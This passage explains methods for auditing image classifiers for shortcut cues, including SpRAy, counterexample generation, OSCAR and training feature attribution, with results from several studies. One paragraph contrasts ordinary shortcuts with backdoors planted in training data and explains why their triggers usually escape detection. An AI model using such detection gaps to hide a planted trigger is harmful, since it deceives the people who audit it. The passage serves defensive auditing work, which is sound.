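- recognising the copyright tag in upright photographs
- recognising the tag in wide photographs
- recognising hurdles and other riding equipment

The tag probably formed two groups because its position in the shrunken map depends on the shape of the photograph. SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance falls, so one cue can look like two strategies, and SpRAy could group different cues together if they appear in the same place.

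The photographs themselves did not separate in this way, and neither did the neural network's maps of them. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The groups therefore reflected something about the Fisher vector classifier and not just the presence of a tag in some pictures. But the researchers already knew about the tag, so this was a test of SpRAy on a known case.

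The eigenvalues can also help an auditor decide which class to examine first. When the researchers ranked the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Seven other classes looked more suspicious than horses by the average outside-inside ratio. Comparing the accuracy of the two models would have drawn attention to birds, dogs and sheep instead.

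### The padding around the aeroplanes

The researchers also used SpRAy to find a shortcut they had not known about. Their neural network needed square images, so they had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually added plain blue bands above and below the picture.

The network's aeroplane maps had unusually large gaps between several of their smallest eigenvalues. The maps in one small group marked the top and bottom borders. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Checking the original photographs would not have revealed the cue either, because it was introduced when the images were prepared. An auditor needs to examine the images as the model receives them.

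To test this suspicion, the researchers replaced the repeated edge pixels with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise, or avoided padding by cropping the photograph to a square. All five changes lowered the average "aeroplane" score for photographs of aeroplanes. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour or cropping did.

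The drop with noise is weak evidence by itself, because a noisy border could disturb even a network that had never used the padding. Photographs without aeroplanes provide stronger evidence. A suitable plain colour around these pictures raised their "aeroplane" score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The rise was larger for about 3,800 wide photographs, which had bands at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, which had bands at the sides. These results fit a network that learned from pictures of the sky, and general damage to the image would be a poor explanation for them.

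Most of the relevance in the network's aeroplane maps was on the aeroplanes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network did not mainly depend on the padding. They measured average changes in the score, so their experiment shows that the padding affected the score but not how many answers depended on it.

### Larger collections and deliberate triggers

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended SpRAy to ImageNet, which has far more classes and images than PASCAL VOC. They argue that finding unknown cues calls for this kind of automated search, because TCAV can only test concepts that someone supplies, and what people find in individual maps depends on their attentiveness and knowledge of the subject.

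They also distinguish ordinary shortcuts from backdoors, which are triggers that someone plants in training data, usually with harmful intent. A backdoor makes the model ignore valid evidence when the trigger is present. An ordinary shortcut is harder to detect because it usually appears alongside valid evidence and has a weaker effect. However, some of the original training images still contain the cue, so an auditor can find it by studying those images and the model together. A backdoor's trigger is usually missing from the data that remains after training. Grouping the saliency maps of that data would then be unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because none of the images would activate it.

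### SpRAy in the 2026 reproduction study

In a reproduction study published in April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version of each 1,000-image dataset, the cue matched the label in 98% of images, so each class of 500 had only ten exceptions.

Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. One network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, with background brightness as the shortcut. Its accuracy was 97.5% on validation images, but 51.1% on test images with equal numbers of every combination of square and background, and 1.8% on the worst combination.

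The researchers then used SpRAy to sort images by the cue. The table covers the rarer combinations of label and cue. For the tissue samples it shows a version of the dataset with exceptions in only one class:

| Task | Cue | Rare images present | Images placed in the rare groups | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
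| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 10 and 10 | No usable groups | – |

SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares. Its poor result for the watermark is surprising, since the original demonstration of SpRAy used a copyright tag. In this dataset, every photograph had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which is harder to separate than a tag that is either present or absent.

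An auditor doesn't need every image sorted correctly to notice a shortcut, though. The group of 30 faces contained about six of the ten exceptions. Exceptions therefore made up about 20% of the group, compared with 2% of the whole class, so someone looking through those photographs might still notice the bold watermarks.

In another respect the test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which cue they hoped to find. They tried many settings, and since standard clustering programs almost never gave usable groups, they drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have obtained the same groups.

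Some of the failures might have been useful to an auditor. In one version of the tissue dataset, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture, which by chance appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour dataset, it grouped faces by background colour. The researchers were looking for hospital and gender, so they counted these patterns as distractions and did not test whether the networks relied on them. An auditor looking for unnamed strategies should treat both as suspected shortcuts.

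Layer choice mattered more than any other setting. SpRAy can group images by scores computed inside the network as well as by pixel scores. The internal scores can separate cues that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and the shape of a cell. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, and layers near the end usually did for the other tasks. Scores from deep layers can't be shown as a readable heatmap, so the auditor has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

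### Generating counterexamples

Changing an image until the classifier changes its answer can reveal cues that maps show badly. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour and can't highlight the absence of a feature. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, works as follows:

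1. An image generator alters a photograph slightly, until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. A "teacher", such as a human expert, judges whether the object's true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered photograph is a counterexample, and the program adds it to the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged dataset.

An auditor can stop after the second step. Suppose the generator adds make-up to a dark-haired person and the classifier changes its answer to "blond". The hair is still dark, so the classifier must have responded to something else. In the paper's examples, the generator changed make-up, the boldness of the copyright tag and the size of a follicle, and nobody had to name these cues beforehand.

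The result depends heavily on the generator. The table gives accuracy before correction and after correction with each of four generators, averaged over the four combinations of label and cue:

| Task | Before correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Tissue samples | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

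Three of the four generators failed to improve the classifier on at least one task. Bender and colleagues attribute this to faults such as favouring changes that affect few pixels and producing too little variety. So a classifier may still have a shortcut even if a generator produces no suspicious changes.

Accuracy on the squares fell to chance when the teacher accepted and rejected images at random, so the gains came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from extra images. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which an auditor wouldn't usually have. But a human teacher also improved the classifier on the squares.

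In the reproduction study, Delzer and Bender compared this method with four other ways of correcting a classifier, and it had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets. On one version of the tissue dataset, it left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, reached 81.8% there. The other four methods require information about which images carry the cue, and they usually did worse when SpRAy supplied it. One of them fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the smiling task. Both researchers also worked on the counterexample paper, and the two papers share many figures, so the study does not independently confirm the method.

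### When the attribute has a name but no known location

Sometimes an auditor can name an attribute but not its visible signs. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't say which features indicate it. If a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, a network can use those features as a shortcut to predict the disease.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) describe a test for this called OSCAR. It compares three networks: the suspect network, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and a network trained to predict sex. OSCAR divides each saliency map into regions and ranks the regions by average score. It then takes each region's median rank over the test images to produce one ranking per network.

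If the suspect network ranks regions much as the sex network does, it may be using signs of sex. But all three networks might favour the centre of the image or a conspicuous edge. OSCAR therefore removes what the baseline can explain:

ρ = (r_SX − r_SB · r_XB) / √( (1 − r_SB²)(1 − r_XB²) )

S is the suspect network, X is the sex network, B is the baseline, and each r is the correlation between two rankings. If r_SX is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.5, ρ is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47.

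Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. In the training data, the label almost coincided with gender or sex. For faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the pattern. The values of ρ were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

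They also trained a simple classifier to read sex from the suspect networks' internal activity. With ResNet-50 on X-rays, the classifier's AUC was 0.924 for the suspect network and 0.909 for the balanced one. Both networks contained information about sex, although the balanced one did much better on its worst group of patients. Finding an attribute inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it for its task.

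As a further test, the researchers reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR linked to sex and strengthened the regions linked to the task. For the ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. It averaged only 21.1% when the region scores were shuffled, so the regions OSCAR found clearly mattered for that network. On X-rays, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with a ResNet-50, and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with another type of network. The X-ray results therefore do little to confirm the regions OSCAR found.

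OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute and reasonably faithful maps. It is useful when nobody knows where that attribute appears in the image, but it doesn't identify which attribute to suspect.

### From a few images to the training data

SpRAy or a generator may leave an auditor with only a handful of suspicious images. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to find more. From a few images with the cue and a few without it, a program estimates a direction h in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. It then gives every image x in the dataset a score:

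s = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the network's activity for that image. People check the images with the highest scores and correct the labels, and the program estimates the direction again. This can turn a few examples into a count without anyone inspecting the whole dataset. The direction may also include valid evidence. Pahde and colleagues warn that in skin images, for instance, the colours of a lesion can be mixed up with natural variation in skin tone.

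An auditor may also want to know where the network learned the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* combines two questions: which training images most affected an answer, and which parts of those images mattered. Each image produces a gradient showing how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image. The method compares the gradients for a test image and a training image:

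S = cos(g_test, g_train)

If they point in similar directions, learning from the training image also helps with the test image. A high S therefore means the training image is influential. The method then calculates how S changes with each pixel of the training image to produce a saliency map of that image.

The paper tests the method on a case with a known answer. A model learns to add two inputs, but only one training example has a nonzero second input. When the model predicts from the second input alone, the method correctly gives all the credit to the second input of that example. With photographs, the map for a training image can change with the test image. If the training image shows a person and a dog, the map highlights the person when the test image is of a person and the dog when it is of a dog.

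This is how the researchers found the red patch that one network used to tell sheep from cows. But the map of a training image is still a gradient map and could mark a patch just because the patch is conspicuous. Covering the patch in the training images and retraining the network would test whether the patch had mattered.

### Models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge collections of images, often without labels. Bender and colleagues say that such models can still learn shortcuts. They cite *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) and research showing that foundation models for tissue samples encode differences between scanners and laboratory procedures.

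Foundation models make auditing harder because many classifiers can be built on one model, and a cue that is harmless in one task may be a shortcut in another. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the tests for each task.

Bender and colleagues' results suggest that a foundation model can help but doesn't remove the problem. On tissue samples with a strong link between hospital and diagnosis, a network trained from scratch averaged 55.3% accuracy across the four combinations of diagnosis and hospital. A simple classifier built on UNI, a foundation model for tissue images, reached 70.6%, and counterexamples raised this to 75.2%. The final classifier still learned from 1,000 biased images, so this experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from UNI.

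### Turning a suspicion into a finding

Statistics on existing images can mislead an auditor about what a model uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both models recognised more of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without. But the neural network's maps marked horses and riders, so it may have recognised the distinctive tall, narrow outline of a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump, rather than the hurdle. The researchers drew this conclusion from maps, and only editing out the hurdles would test it directly.

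The aeroplane experiment is a good model for such a test because the researchers replaced the padding in several ways and added it to images from other classes. An auditor could test the hurdle cue similarly by replacing hurdles with grass, sand and blurred background in turn, then pasting hurdles into photographs without horses. Editing random areas of the same size would show how much any edit affects the model's output. Running the test on every suitable image and reporting how many answers change would show how much the cue matters in practice.

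The table sets out what an auditor can conclude about a suspected shortcut:

| | Intervention confirms that the model relies on the cue | Intervention does not confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **The map looks plausible** | The model uses the shortcut even though the map looks normal. The cue may lie on the object or have no location, or the map may be unfaithful. | The audit has found no fault, but only for the cues tested. The plausible map is not evidence that the model has no other shortcuts. |
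| **The map looks odd** | If the map marks the same cue, it is right to do so. The auditor can report the shortcut and how often it changes the answer. | The map may be a false alarm, or another cue may have kept the answer the same. The auditor should try adding the cue and compare the maps with those of a control model. |

The right-hand column also includes suspicions that nobody has tested. An audit report should list these separately from suspicions that failed several good tests, since they may remain only because editing was difficult.

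### Language models

Some of these methods have counterparts for text. Researchers had already traced language models' answers to words in their training data before *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applied the approach to images. According to the paper, a word usually means something by itself, whereas a pixel has little meaning without its neighbours. An auditor may therefore recognise a suspicious word more easily than a suspicious patch of an image. Bender and colleagues note that most earlier work on training with counterexamples concerned text, often with examples written by hand. An auditor can edit a sentence without an image generator, but still has to run the model on the edited sentence to find out whether the changed word mattered.
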